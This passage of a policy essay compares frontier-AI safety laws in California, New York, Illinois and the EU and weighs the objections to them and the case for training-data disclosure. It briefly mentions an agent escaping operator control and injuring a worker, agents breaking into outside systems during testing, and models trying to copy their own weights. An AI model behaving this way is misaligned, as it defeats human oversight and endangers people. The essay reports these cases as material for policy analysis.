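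Large developers must provide a channel for anonymous internal reports, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, except with anyone a report accuses. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee shows that the report probably contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

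Only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties under the law. The penalties depend on how serious the violation is, up to $1 million per violation. The Future of Privacy Forum contrasts these penalties with the fines in the vetoed SB 1047, which would have risen with the cost of training the model.

### A worked example

Suppose a company had $2 billion in revenue in 2026. On 4 January 2027 it begins training a model that it expects to take 2 × 10^26 operations. It releases the model on 1 June. On 10 July it discovers that the model, running as an agent in a factory, escaped its operators' control and injured a worker. Under SB 53 the company must do the following:

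- From 4 January, have a safety framework on its website and follow it, notify its risk staff of their rights and run the anonymous reporting channel.
- Every three months, send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, unless it has set another reasonable schedule.
- By 1 June, publish a transparency report with the basic facts about the model and summaries of its risk assessments.
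- By 25 July, report the injury to the Office of Emergency Services. If it finds on 10 July that the incident poses an imminent danger to other workers, it has until the same time on 11 July to tell an appropriate authority.
- By 31 August, if it materially changes its framework on 1 August in response, publish the new version and its reasons.
- By January 2028, review the framework.

SB 53 does not require the company to withdraw the model, switch it off or tell other factories that use it. The company's own framework might require any of these, and workplace safety and negligence laws would still apply.

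Suppose the company reported the injury a month late and had also skipped a test it had promised in its framework. If a court treated these as two violations, the maximum penalty would be $2 million, or 0.1 per cent of the company's annual revenue. Delaying the release could easily cost more. For a company of this size, the penalty matters mainly because it comes with a public lawsuit.

### New York and Illinois

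Other states have adopted much of California's approach. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which all cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, describes signs of a consensus that developers should adopt and publish frameworks, and mentions bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

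New York nearly banned companies from releasing frontier models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban was in the version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that legislators passed in June 2025. It was a principle in Schuett and colleagues' sense, because it limited what developers could do but didn't specify a method. The Future of Privacy Forum reported that fines would have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

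Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes to it. She signed the resulting amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. The amendment repeals the original article and replaces it with one organised around transparency requirements, reporting and disclosure (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). It also lowered the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

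The amended act is still stricter than SB 53 in some ways. Kodama and Chen report that developers must disclose incidents within 72 hours and write more detailed frameworks. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state every two years and help fund the office that oversees them. The state's Department of Financial Services can write regulations under the act and may consider additional reporting requirements. New York can therefore turn principles into specific rules without passing another law, and the developers' payments can help pay for the expertise that Schuett and colleagues thought governments urgently needed.

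Illinois adopted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in July 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists much the same framework topics as California's law, including internal use, cybersecurity and outside evaluation. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the same annual review and 30-day deadline for publishing a material change. According to Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

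Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 53 both require an anonymous reporting channel, with monthly updates and quarterly summaries for directors. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) incorrectly presents these requirements as going beyond California. By contrast, New York's act has no whistleblower provisions, as the same firm notes.

### Independent audits

Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring independent audits. A large frontier developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and that the developer must publish a high-level summary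 within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report.

How much the audits add will depend on what the auditors examine. Crowell & Moring says they cover a model's risks and the company's safeguards. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* and the law firm Wilson Sonsini describe them more narrowly, as checks on compliance with the act's framework requirements. Under the narrower description, an auditor could catch a company that skipped a promised test, but a company that promised little could pass easily. Even a narrow audit would give someone outside the company a reason to look at its records every year, which SB 53 does not.

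The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which are better established in accounting than in the new field of AI auditing. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 also required audits, but the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee delayed them until 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, and the final law left them out.

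California added two more laws on the subject in September 2026. AB 1405 creates the registry of AI auditors mentioned earlier. SB 813 deals with independent verification organisations, private bodies that check AI systems. The registry may help a company find a qualified auditor, but neither the registry nor SB 53 requires the company to hire one.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act imposes the broadest duties. According to Schuett and colleagues, developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the act's term for the most capable ones, must evaluate these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the European AI Office. Kodama and Chen write that the duties apply to every company that has used at least 10^25 operations to train a model available in the EU, unless the AI Office grants a waiver. That threshold is a tenth of California's, and the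 duties apply regardless of a company's revenue.

The duty to reduce systemic risk is a general principle, and the EU's Code of Practice sets out how companies can meet it. Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety and security chapter, while Meta has declined. A company that does not sign must show by other adequate means that it complies with the act, such as by comparing its own measures with the code's, and can expect more requests for information. The code has applied to signatories since August 2025, and Kodama and Chen gave August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

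The code covers much the same dangers as SB 53, plus harmful manipulation, and is more demanding on two points in particular. On security, SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it protects its weights and then do what it describes. Signatories to the code must set a security goal that covers, at a minimum, outside attackers who do not work for a state and insider threats, including a model that tries to copy itself out of the company's systems. They must then adopt measures that meet the goal.

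Under the code, signatories should also have qualified independent evaluators test each new frontier model, unless the model is about as safe as an existing one, or safer. The evaluators should have enough staff, computing power and information, and may need a version of the model with few safeguards and access to its written reasoning. The code recommends giving them at least twenty working days of access before release. Unlike the promise in the earlier example, this standard does not depend on what a company wrote in its own framework.

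The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. A signatory has two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Stolen weights count as a cybersecurity breach, so a signatory would have to report the theft to the EU within five days, even where California doesn't require a report.

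| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from 2028 | Code from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Developers covered | Above 10^26 operations; stricter duties above $500 million in revenue | Two tiers, as in California | Two tiers, as in California | At least 10^25 operations; no revenue test |
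| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside checks | Developer describes its approach | No required audit | Annual independent audit | Independent evaluation of most new frontier models |
| Whistleblowers | Protection from retaliation; anonymous channel at large developers | No provisions | Anonymous channel; state hotline | Protection from retaliation |

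If the factory injury also met the other laws' definitions, the company would have until 13 July to report it in New York and Illinois, and until 25 July in the EU. If the worker had died, the EU deadline would have been 20 July. A company that operates in all these jurisdictions will probably work to the shortest deadline.

### Disclosure and limits on conduct

The laws differ most when a developer knows that its model is dangerous. Suppose tests show that a new model can give expert help with making a biological weapon, and that the developer's filters block only some of the requests.

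In California, a large developer would have to summarise these results when it released the model, though it could redact details to protect public safety. It would have to strengthen the filters or delay the release if its framework promised to do so. If the framework left the decision to the chief executive, nothing in SB 53 would stop the release. The Legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care", but it did not require them to do so. The amended RAISE Act's findings include nearly the same sentence.

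Some of SB 53's duties limit a company's conduct regardless of what its framework says. A company may not punish protected employees, mislead the public about catastrophic risk or conceal a critical safety incident from the state. These duties govern what other people find out about a danger, but the company still decides whether to accept it.

Illinois keeps that arrangement and adds an auditor, who might discover that the company had ignored its own promise. In the EU, the developer would have to reduce the risk even if it had promised nothing, and it could not remove that duty by rewriting its policy. The company, and then the AI Office, would judge how much it had to reduce the risk. The EU's laws are the closest of these to what Schuett and colleagues recommended, and the most reliant on a regulator able and willing to challenge a company's judgement.

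## Objections to safety obligations, and the replies

Most American objections to safety obligations developed in 2024, during the fight over SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced that February. Critics of SB 53, which Wiener also wrote, repeated some of these objections a year later, although that bill required much less.

### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, according to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). It also covered models made by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms". These were mainly mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage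 from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or serious crimes that a model committed with little human oversight.

Before training began, a developer would have had to protect the model against theft by well-resourced attackers, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol detailed enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm and record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have gone ahead.

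The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the later bill, also describes how the state would have enforced SB 1047. A new Board of Frontier Models would have overseen the rules. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to find out whether a customer intended to train a covered model. The penalty for a first offence would have been up to 10 per cent of what the developer spent on computing to train the model, rising to as much as 30 per cent for a repeat offence. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

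In August 2024 Wiener weakened the bill to help it through the Assembly. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that he removed a penalty for perjury and changed the legal standard for developers from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". The blogger Zvi pointed out in *Guide to SB 1047* that reasonable care is the default standard in common law and does not require a developer to prevent every harm.

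The bill divided AI researchers. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, while Yann LeCun, who shares a Turing Award with them, opposed it, as did Fei-Fei Li, who helped lead the expert group that Newsom appointed after the veto. Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported it. OpenAI opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. Anthropic concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs but found parts of it "concerning or ambiguous", according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024). The San Francisco Public Press counted 165 companies and organisations that registered opposition. The Legislature still passed the bill, by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate.

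Newsom thought selecting models by size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, while smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether the system worked in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions, and that it was not based on an empirical study of where AI was heading. But he said California might have to act alone if Congress did not.

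In a statement from his office, Senator Wiener complained that Newsom's veto message criticised SB 1047 both for not going far enough and for going too far. Those criticisms are compatible, since a badly aimed rule can miss dangerous models and burden harmless ones. But SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, also selects developers by computing power and size. SB 53 is also harder to update, since SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the compute threshold from 2027. The bills differ most in what they require of developers, which suggests that these requirements had more to do with the veto than Newsom's message implied.

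### Regulating uses instead

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, raise the more basic objection that more thorough testing cannot make a model safe, because the danger depends on how the model is used. They compare making a model that nobody can misuse to making "a computer that can't be used for bad things". For example, a model might write an email that asks an employee to check an invoice on a linked page. Whether the email is fraudulent depends on who sends it and what is on the page, and the model has no information about either.

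Engineers in other fields usually assess safety this way. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which engineers assess for particular roads, speed limits and weather. Safety work on frontier models, by contrast, typically concerns dangers that do not depend on a specific application, such as whether a model can evade human control.

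If safety depends on context, regulating what people do with models seems natural. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, who opposed SB 1047, preferred measures against specific abuses, such as deepfake pornography, along with watermarks on AI-generated material and more investment in security testing.

Cullen (2024) replies in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that although some precautions belong in the surrounding system or at the point of use, others make more sense in the model itself. Expert help with growing a dangerous virus, for example, is risky in almost any setting. A developer can train a model once to refuse such requests. Otherwise, thousands of businesses that build products on the model would each have to add their own filter.

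Ball and Ramakrishnan agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that safety often depends on the systems and processes around a model. But they see this as a reason to regulate frontier developers, because they expect those developers to build and control most of the widely used systems and processes. Citing the researcher Jeffrey Ding, they also argue that a new general-purpose technology brings most of its economic benefits as people throughout the economy find uses for it. They add that a company will experiment less if it has to write a risk plan for each use.

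Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no test can certify a model as safe, and a law that treated a passed test as a certificate would mislead people. But their argument is mainly about misuse, and it is much weaker when a model breaks into outside systems while its developer is testing it, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. That is because a law on customers' conduct would not have applied to anyone involved.

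A government can also impose both safety obligations and liability for harm. In the same session as SB 53, California enacted AB 316, which stops businesses from avoiding responsibility for harm by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* explains that AB 316 applies to companies that develop, modify or use AI.

### Thresholds that select the wrong models

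Compute thresholds can miss dangerous models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and programming, and that SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. Microsoft research suggested that o1-mini had about 100 billion parameters, though that figure may be wrong. By the formula given earlier, a model that size would need about 167 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, more than four times the 36 trillion used to train Qwen3-8B.

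Models like o1 also perform better when they have more time to work on a question. A threshold for training compute does not count the computation this takes, or the combined effect of hundreds of small models working together.

Newsom's concern about specialised models also has some support. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed an AI system for designing medicines to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 potential chemical weapons, some predicted to be more lethal than known ones. SB 53 would not cover such a system at any size, because the bill applies only to general-purpose models.

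Compute thresholds also cover harmless models. As computing gets cheaper, more companies can afford 10^26 operations, and eventually an ordinary model will exceed the threshold. Wiener added the $100 million condition to SB 1047 for this reason. A law could instead cover any model with a dangerous capability, regardless of compute, but then a company could escape regulation by not testing for one.

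Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate companies that spend a large amount, such as $1 billion a year, on developing advanced AI. They compare frontier developers to banks, which governments regulate as a whole because a bank's failure can make its products risky overnight. A pharmaceutical company, by contrast, cannot usually make a drug more dangerous after shipping it. Legislators could also track a few companies more easily than constantly changing models. And a covered company could report regularly on everything it was developing, without anyone having to decide when a modified model counts as a new one.

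A company could try to stay below a spending threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Banking regulators already deal with this tactic, and it would be easy to spot in an industry with so few leading companies. Small developers are a more serious problem. Newsom's expert group warned that thresholds based on a developer's size could miss companies like China's DeepSeek while covering large companies in other industries that were only experimenting with AI. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups quoted this warning in their letter opposing SB 53.

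A threshold based on AI spending addresses half of the warning, since an oil company that experiments with chatbots will not spend $1 billion developing them. But it would not cover small developers of dangerous models. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer if dangerous capabilities spread to such developers. Strict limits on who may possess a model would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan would at least invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure from attack.

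SB 53 reserves its main duties for developers that meet both a compute test and a revenue test, so it misses any developer that fails either one. Legislators could instead cover developers that meet at least one of the tests. The EU's solution is to let its regulator also consider a model's number of users, dataset size and measured capabilities, and to let a scientific panel warn the regulator about models below the EU's threshold.

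Critics of compute thresholds are right that training compute is a poor measure of danger. This matters less when the threshold only decides who has to test, because wrongly including a harmless model just gives its developer some unnecessary work. Missing a dangerous model is worse, and no proposed threshold rules that out.

### The evidence for severe risks

Many opponents of safety obligations think the dangers are too speculative to regulate. They argue that if nobody has shown that a model can help cause a catastrophe, the burden of precautions is certain but their benefit is unknown. Supporters answer that proof may come too late to be useful. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, calls this an "evidence dilemma".

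Newsom's experts suggested concentrating on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do with older technology such as a search engine. This is a demanding standard in biology, where much of the relevant information is already public. In one classroom exercise at MIT, students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic viruses, detailed methods for making them, and DNA suppliers that might not screen orders, all within an hour, though following such instructions in a laboratory is much harder than finding them.

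Hong and colleagues tested the practical part in a randomised trial of 153 novices, published in February 2026. Help from AI models gave no visible advantage in completing the core sequence of laboratory tasks. Of the novices who had this help, 5.2 per cent completed the sequence, compared with 6.6 per cent of those who did not.

These percentages come from very few people. If the two groups were nearly equal in size, about four people succeeded with AI and five without it. Even if ten people had succeeded with AI, twice as many as without, the difference would not have been statistically significant by the usual standard. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not make the work easy for beginners, but it is weak evidence against a smaller benefit, and it did not test people with scientific training. Developers have since released much more capable models.

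This kind of uncertainty is a better argument against bans than against mandatory tests. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that disclosure rules were "evidence-generating policy", which could help governments decide what else to regulate. A duty to test for biological risks is useful even if the tests find nothing, whereas a licensing system is hard to justify until someone finds a danger. The 2026 incidents have made the objection much weaker in cybersecurity.

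### Small firms, open weights and China

Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, among others, warned that SB 1047's liability rules would stifle "Little Tech". Some opponents also misleadingly claimed that developers could go to jail if other people misused their products.

The thresholds largely address the concern about small firms. A start-up that built its product on someone else's model would have had almost no duties under SB 1047 unless it spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning. The next year, the Chamber of Commerce and its allies made nearly the opposite complaint about SB 53, that it left out small companies with dangerous models.

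Developers who publish their models' weights had a stronger objection. SB 1047 would have required them to test what other people could do by modifying a model, including by removing its safeguards, and would have barred them from releasing it if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They would not have had to shut down copies outside their control, but for a sufficiently capable model, the only way to comply might have been to keep the weights private. Supporters could accept that result, since nobody can recall published weights. But researchers who study open models would have lost the ability to examine such a model directly and would have had to rely on what the company disclosed.

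SB 53 does not ban risky releases, so this objection applies to it much less. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies still wanted the bill to state explicitly that a developer is not responsible for a model that unrelated companies have substantially changed.

Estimates of what the laws would cost are hard to find, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes none from the business groups' letter. The Little Hoover Commission, a California watchdog agency, reported that AI could add more than $400 billion to the state's economy by 2030, but that figure does not estimate how much regulation would take away. A hypothetical compliance cost of $5 million a year would be at most 1 per cent of revenue for any company subject to SB 53's main duties. Those duties do not apply to the many start-ups that such a cost would ruin.

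Some critics suspect that large companies want regulation because it keeps out competitors. This has some plausibility because Anthropic, in its letter supporting SB 53, said the bill would formalise practices that it and several rivals already followed, so they had little to lose from the law. But the law exempts smaller competitors from most of its duties, which makes it poorly suited to burdening them. Some large companies also resisted regulation. According to the San Francisco Public Press, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat compliance with federal or international frameworks as compliance with state law, and Meta set up a political fund to fight regulation.

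One objection is that a law that slows American developers helps Chinese ones. The strength of this objection depends on how much delay the law causes. SB 1047 could have stopped a release, while SB 53 has no waiting period. Security rules might protect an American lead, because a foreign government that stole a model would benefit from all the work that went into it. The business groups raised a narrower worry, that foreign hackers would steal the confidential risk summaries that companies send to the state. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to limit access to staff who need the information, but whether that is enough depends on how well the office protects it.

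### Ball and Kokotajlo's compromise

Dean Ball criticized SB 1047, and Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, supported it. Their joint proposal for the Foundation for American Innovation, described earlier, asked companies to disclose new capabilities, training goals and safety arguments. Ball and Ramakrishnan later wrote the paper on regulating companies.

Ball and Kokotajlo started from their shared uncertainty. Some forecasters expected AI to matter about as much as word processing over the next decade, and others expected machines more capable than people. The leading companies had largely stopped publishing their most advanced research. The two feared that an uninformed public might pass bad laws, or fail to pass laws it needed. Disclosure would help in either case, so they did not have to agree about how dangerous AI was.

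One plan would avoid several of the objections to SB 1047. Companies would publish their arguments that a model was safe but would not need a regulator's approval, so there would be little delay. They would use their own safety plans to decide what counted as a major new capability, so nobody would have to treat computing power as a measure of danger. They would announce such a capability when they first observed it, even if the model was months from release, and could do so anonymously through the federal government's AI Safety Institute. A legislature could require all this, or companies could do it voluntarily.

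SB 53 follows part of this plan, but it does not require companies to publish the goals they train a model to follow or to tell the public about dangerous capabilities in unreleased models.

Like SB 53, Ball and Kokotajlo's plan would let a company release a model it had admitted was dangerous, so it does not settle the dispute over SB 1047's central duty. They expected outsiders to examine and criticize companies' safety arguments, but a company could ignore the criticism.

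### The complaint that SB 53 is too weak

People who wanted SB 1047 object that SB 53, the law that replaced it, is too weak. SB 53 was a modest bill to begin with, and the Legislature weakened it further in the weeks before it passed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says most of these changes were meant to satisfy opponents.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 before the final amendments | SB 53 as signed |
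|---|---|---|---|
| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | No general ban | No general ban |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute; 30% for repeat offences | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | From 2030 | None |
| Theft of model weights | Report if it increases the risk of critical harm | Report even if nobody is hurt | Report only if someone dies or is injured |
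| Changes to the thresholds | State agency | Attorney general | Legislature |

The final amendments also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. This excludes the outside testers companies hire to look for dangers, who may be among the first to find one.

Newsom's experts recommended a "trust but verify" approach, and SB 53 is weaker on verification. The San Francisco Public Press notes that the law gives the state no authority to check what companies redact from their frameworks. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general read the full documents. Because SB 53 also dropped independent audits, nobody outside a company has a right to see whether it has met its own standards, unless the attorney general obtains the records in a lawsuit.

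The newspaper also calculates that a $1 million fine for an event that kills 50 people comes to $20,000 a life. That comparison is misleading because the penalty in SB 53 is for breaking the law's own rules, such as failing to report an incident, not for causing deaths. Victims can still sue for negligence. Business groups thought $1 million was too high for what might be a paperwork mistake, and asked for 60 days to correct violations.

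Supporters of SB 53 reply that a stronger bill had just failed. Wiener himself called SB 53 "very light touch", and told a fellow legislator that a serious accident would lead to much harsher rules. The law is defensible as a way of gathering evidence, and later legislatures can add to it, as Illinois did with audits. But its critics are right that it is a weak limit on what companies may do.

The timing of the public reports is a separate problem. They are due when a company releases a model, which is when its staff are busiest. If a report is holding up a release, the people writing it will be under pressure to finish quickly, and safety researchers may spend their time on documents instead of the dangers. Reports due at release may also come too late, since a model can be used internally or stolen before then, and a company may never release a model like the one behind the Hugging Face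 break-in.

Requiring the reports before internal use would catch such a model earlier, but would make the rush worse. It might be better to require public reports every three months, including on any unreleased model much more capable than those on sale. Each report would then be evidence about the models of the next few months. This works only if progress is fairly steady and companies have safeguards strong enough for the models they might have half a year later. If AI systems began to speed up AI research dramatically, three months would be too long to wait.

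Large developers already send the state confidential summaries, but outside researchers cannot use them to judge whether a company's safeguards are keeping up with its models. The business groups called even these summaries unnecessary.

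## The case for training-data transparency instead

Some people who think catastrophic AI risks are too speculative to regulate still want transparency rules for the data AI developers use for training, because that data already exists. Researchers were asking for better records of training data by 2018, well before governments began to consider laws on frontier models.

### From datasheets to a legal duty

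Machine learning researchers had no standard way to document a dataset when Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues wrote *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). They noted that in the electronics industry, every component comes with a datasheet describing its operation, test results and recommended uses. They proposed that every dataset come with a similar document explaining its purpose, its contents, how it was collected and which uses it suits. Suppose a hospital downloads skin photographs to train a system that detects cancer. A datasheet might show that nearly all the patients had pale skin, and the hospital could then look for photographs of darker skin before relying on the system.

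In the same year, Holland, Hosny and colleagues proposed a label for datasets in *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (2018), because AI systems built on incomplete or biased data often produce bad results. The Berkman Klein Center summed up this premise as "garbage in, garbage out" in *The "Dataset Nutrition Label Project" Tackles Dataset Health and Standards* (2019). The project aimed to get developers to examine a dataset before training on it, instead of waiting to assess the finished model.

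The practice spread slowly. *Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) described a similar format that Google had used for more than 20 datasets. Datasheets are still the usual recommendation, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations not to admit any training dataset to their registries without one. But these documents were voluntary and meant mostly for people who worked with data, so a legal duty to inform the public was a much bigger demand.

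Gebru and others made that demand in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, had published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 2,000 people signed it, including Bengio and Musk. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and another researcher about the risks of large language models.

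Three days later they replied on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023). They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought its talk of "powerful digital minds" distracted from worker exploitation, data theft and the concentration of power in a few companies. They called for regulation requiring developers to "document and disclose the training data and model architectures". Mitchell had already told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

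Arguments for data transparency often start from their statement, but they also wanted companies to be accountable for what their products generate. That demand is closer to the liability rules that some opponents of SB 1047 disliked than to a transparency law like AB 2013.

### What disclosure would achieve

One argument for disclosure is that its supporters can point to existing harms instead of forecasting future ones. Models already reproduce prejudices, reveal personal information and copy work without permission, and these problems often begin in the data. Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric AI Governance*, cite an experiment in which researchers got ChatGPT to reproduce training data that included personal information about dozens of people. In 2023 this was a good reason to put data first, since supporters of safety obligations could point mainly to future dangers.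 It is a weaker reason now, because they can also point to the break-in at Hugging Face, which nobody has traced to a document in a dataset.

Disclosure also takes relatively little work. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, assessed five training-data summaries, mainly from developers of open models, and gave four a passing grade. They reason that if small teams can write an adequate summary, well-funded companies can too. They are probably right about the labour. But a small team that trains on public datasets reveals little by listing them, whereas a large company may help its rivals or give evidence to someone who wants to sue it by doing the same. Blankvoort and colleagues think developers became more secretive for these two reasons.

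A developer can describe its training data without estimating the probability of a disaster, and supporters of transparency rules add that other people can check the description. Deciding whether a model poses an unreasonable risk requires judgement, unlike the factual question of whether a novel was in its training data. Anthropic's own staff often could not tell whether a model had crossed one of the company's thresholds.

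This contrast is real but easy to exaggerate. Outsiders cannot check a summary of training data without access to the data itself. A company could also truthfully write that it used "publicly available text" without telling a novelist whether it used her book. She would need membership access to find out, which means being able to ask whether a particular work was in the training data and get a yes or no. Much of what a safety law requires is also a matter of fact, such as whether a company ran a test it had promised. An auditor can check that as easily as the contents of a dataset, and perhaps more easily, since nobody can read trillions of words.

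The argument from existing rights has fewer weaknesses. As Blankvoort and colleagues explain, copyright holders cannot verify that AI companies respect their wishes if they do not know what data the companies used. Privacy watchdogs cannot assess whether a model might have learned from sensitive data, and researchers struggle to study what goes into it. If the novelist has a good copyright claim, she needs evidence that the company copied her book, not a new right. This is true even if no one can predict a model's behavior from its training data, and whatever one thinks about catastrophic risk. But the argument supports detailed disclosure, because a short summary might not help her.

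### Data-Centric AI Governance

None of these arguments is a reason to oppose safety obligations. Gupta and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, did offer such a reason. They argued that most proposals regulated the wrong thing because governments had focused on models, especially their size and training compute, when a model's abilities also depend on its data.

They thought this approach would fail for three reasons. Governments did not agree on what a "frontier" or "foundation" model was. Models were becoming more efficient, so later ones might be more capable but still fall below the thresholds. And a small model could match a large one in a narrow area, possibly a dangerous one.

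To illustrate the problem with definitions, they compiled estimates of the training compute of nine models, ranging from 7.6 × 10^21 operations for a small vision model to 5 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini 1.5. Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4, at about 2.2 × 10^25, were both above the EU's threshold of 10^25. None of the nine reached the US threshold of 10^26, although OpenAI had already reported that people were using its models for harmful purposes.

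Their main example of a capable small model comes from image segmentation, in which a model outlines the objects in a picture. On a test called RefCOCO, the model has to outline the object that a phrase describes. The score is based on how closely its outline matches the correct one:

score = area inside both outlines ÷ area inside either outline.

If each outline covers 100 square centimetres and they overlap by 80, they cover 120 in total, so the score is 80 ÷ 120, or about 67 per cent. UniLSeg, a model with 170 million parameters, averaged 81.7 per cent. Google's PaliGemma, with 3 billion parameters, about 18 times as many, averaged 73.4 per cent.

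This is good evidence that parameter counts do not determine ability at a particular task, but poor evidence about data, because the two models differ in design as well as in training data. UniLSeg is a segmentation model, while PaliGemma is meant for many tasks that combine images and text. Gupta and colleagues describe their results as experiments on the role of dataset size, but they took most of the figures from other researchers' papers and did not train the same model on different datasets.

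Efficiency can improve quickly. On ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, researchers raised accuracy from 81.8 to 84.4 per cent in less than a year while cutting computation by 42 per cent, from 17.6 billion to 10.2 billion operations. These must be the operations needed to process one image, because training a model on ImageNet's more than a million images takes far more. Legal thresholds count training operations. A model that needs less computation per image will usually need less for training too, but these figures do not measure training computation.

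The example that best supports their emphasis on data is Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Its 7-billion-parameter version was much worse at answering questions than OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Other researchers then fine-tuned it to answer questions using documents supplied with each question, and it did better than GPT-3.5. The model's size hadn't changed, so the improvement came from the extra training and the documents.

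Gupta and colleagues explain this by dividing what a model does with data into retrieval and derivation. In retrieval, the model repeats something it has seen. Large models are more likely to memorise unusual or duplicated passages than ordinary ones, so a developer cannot count on a huge dataset to dilute a few harmful documents. In derivation, the model combines harmless pieces of information into something new. Their example is a model that learns from basic physics and chemistry textbooks and works out how to build a toy rocket.

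Derivation is a problem for any law that relies on disclosure. If a model can derive dangerous instructions from ordinary textbooks, a list of those textbooks will not reveal the danger. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that derivation is harder to measure than retrieval and may be the greater concern. They also count as data whatever a model receives after its release, including users' prompts and any database a customer connects to it. A developer cannot list this material in advance.

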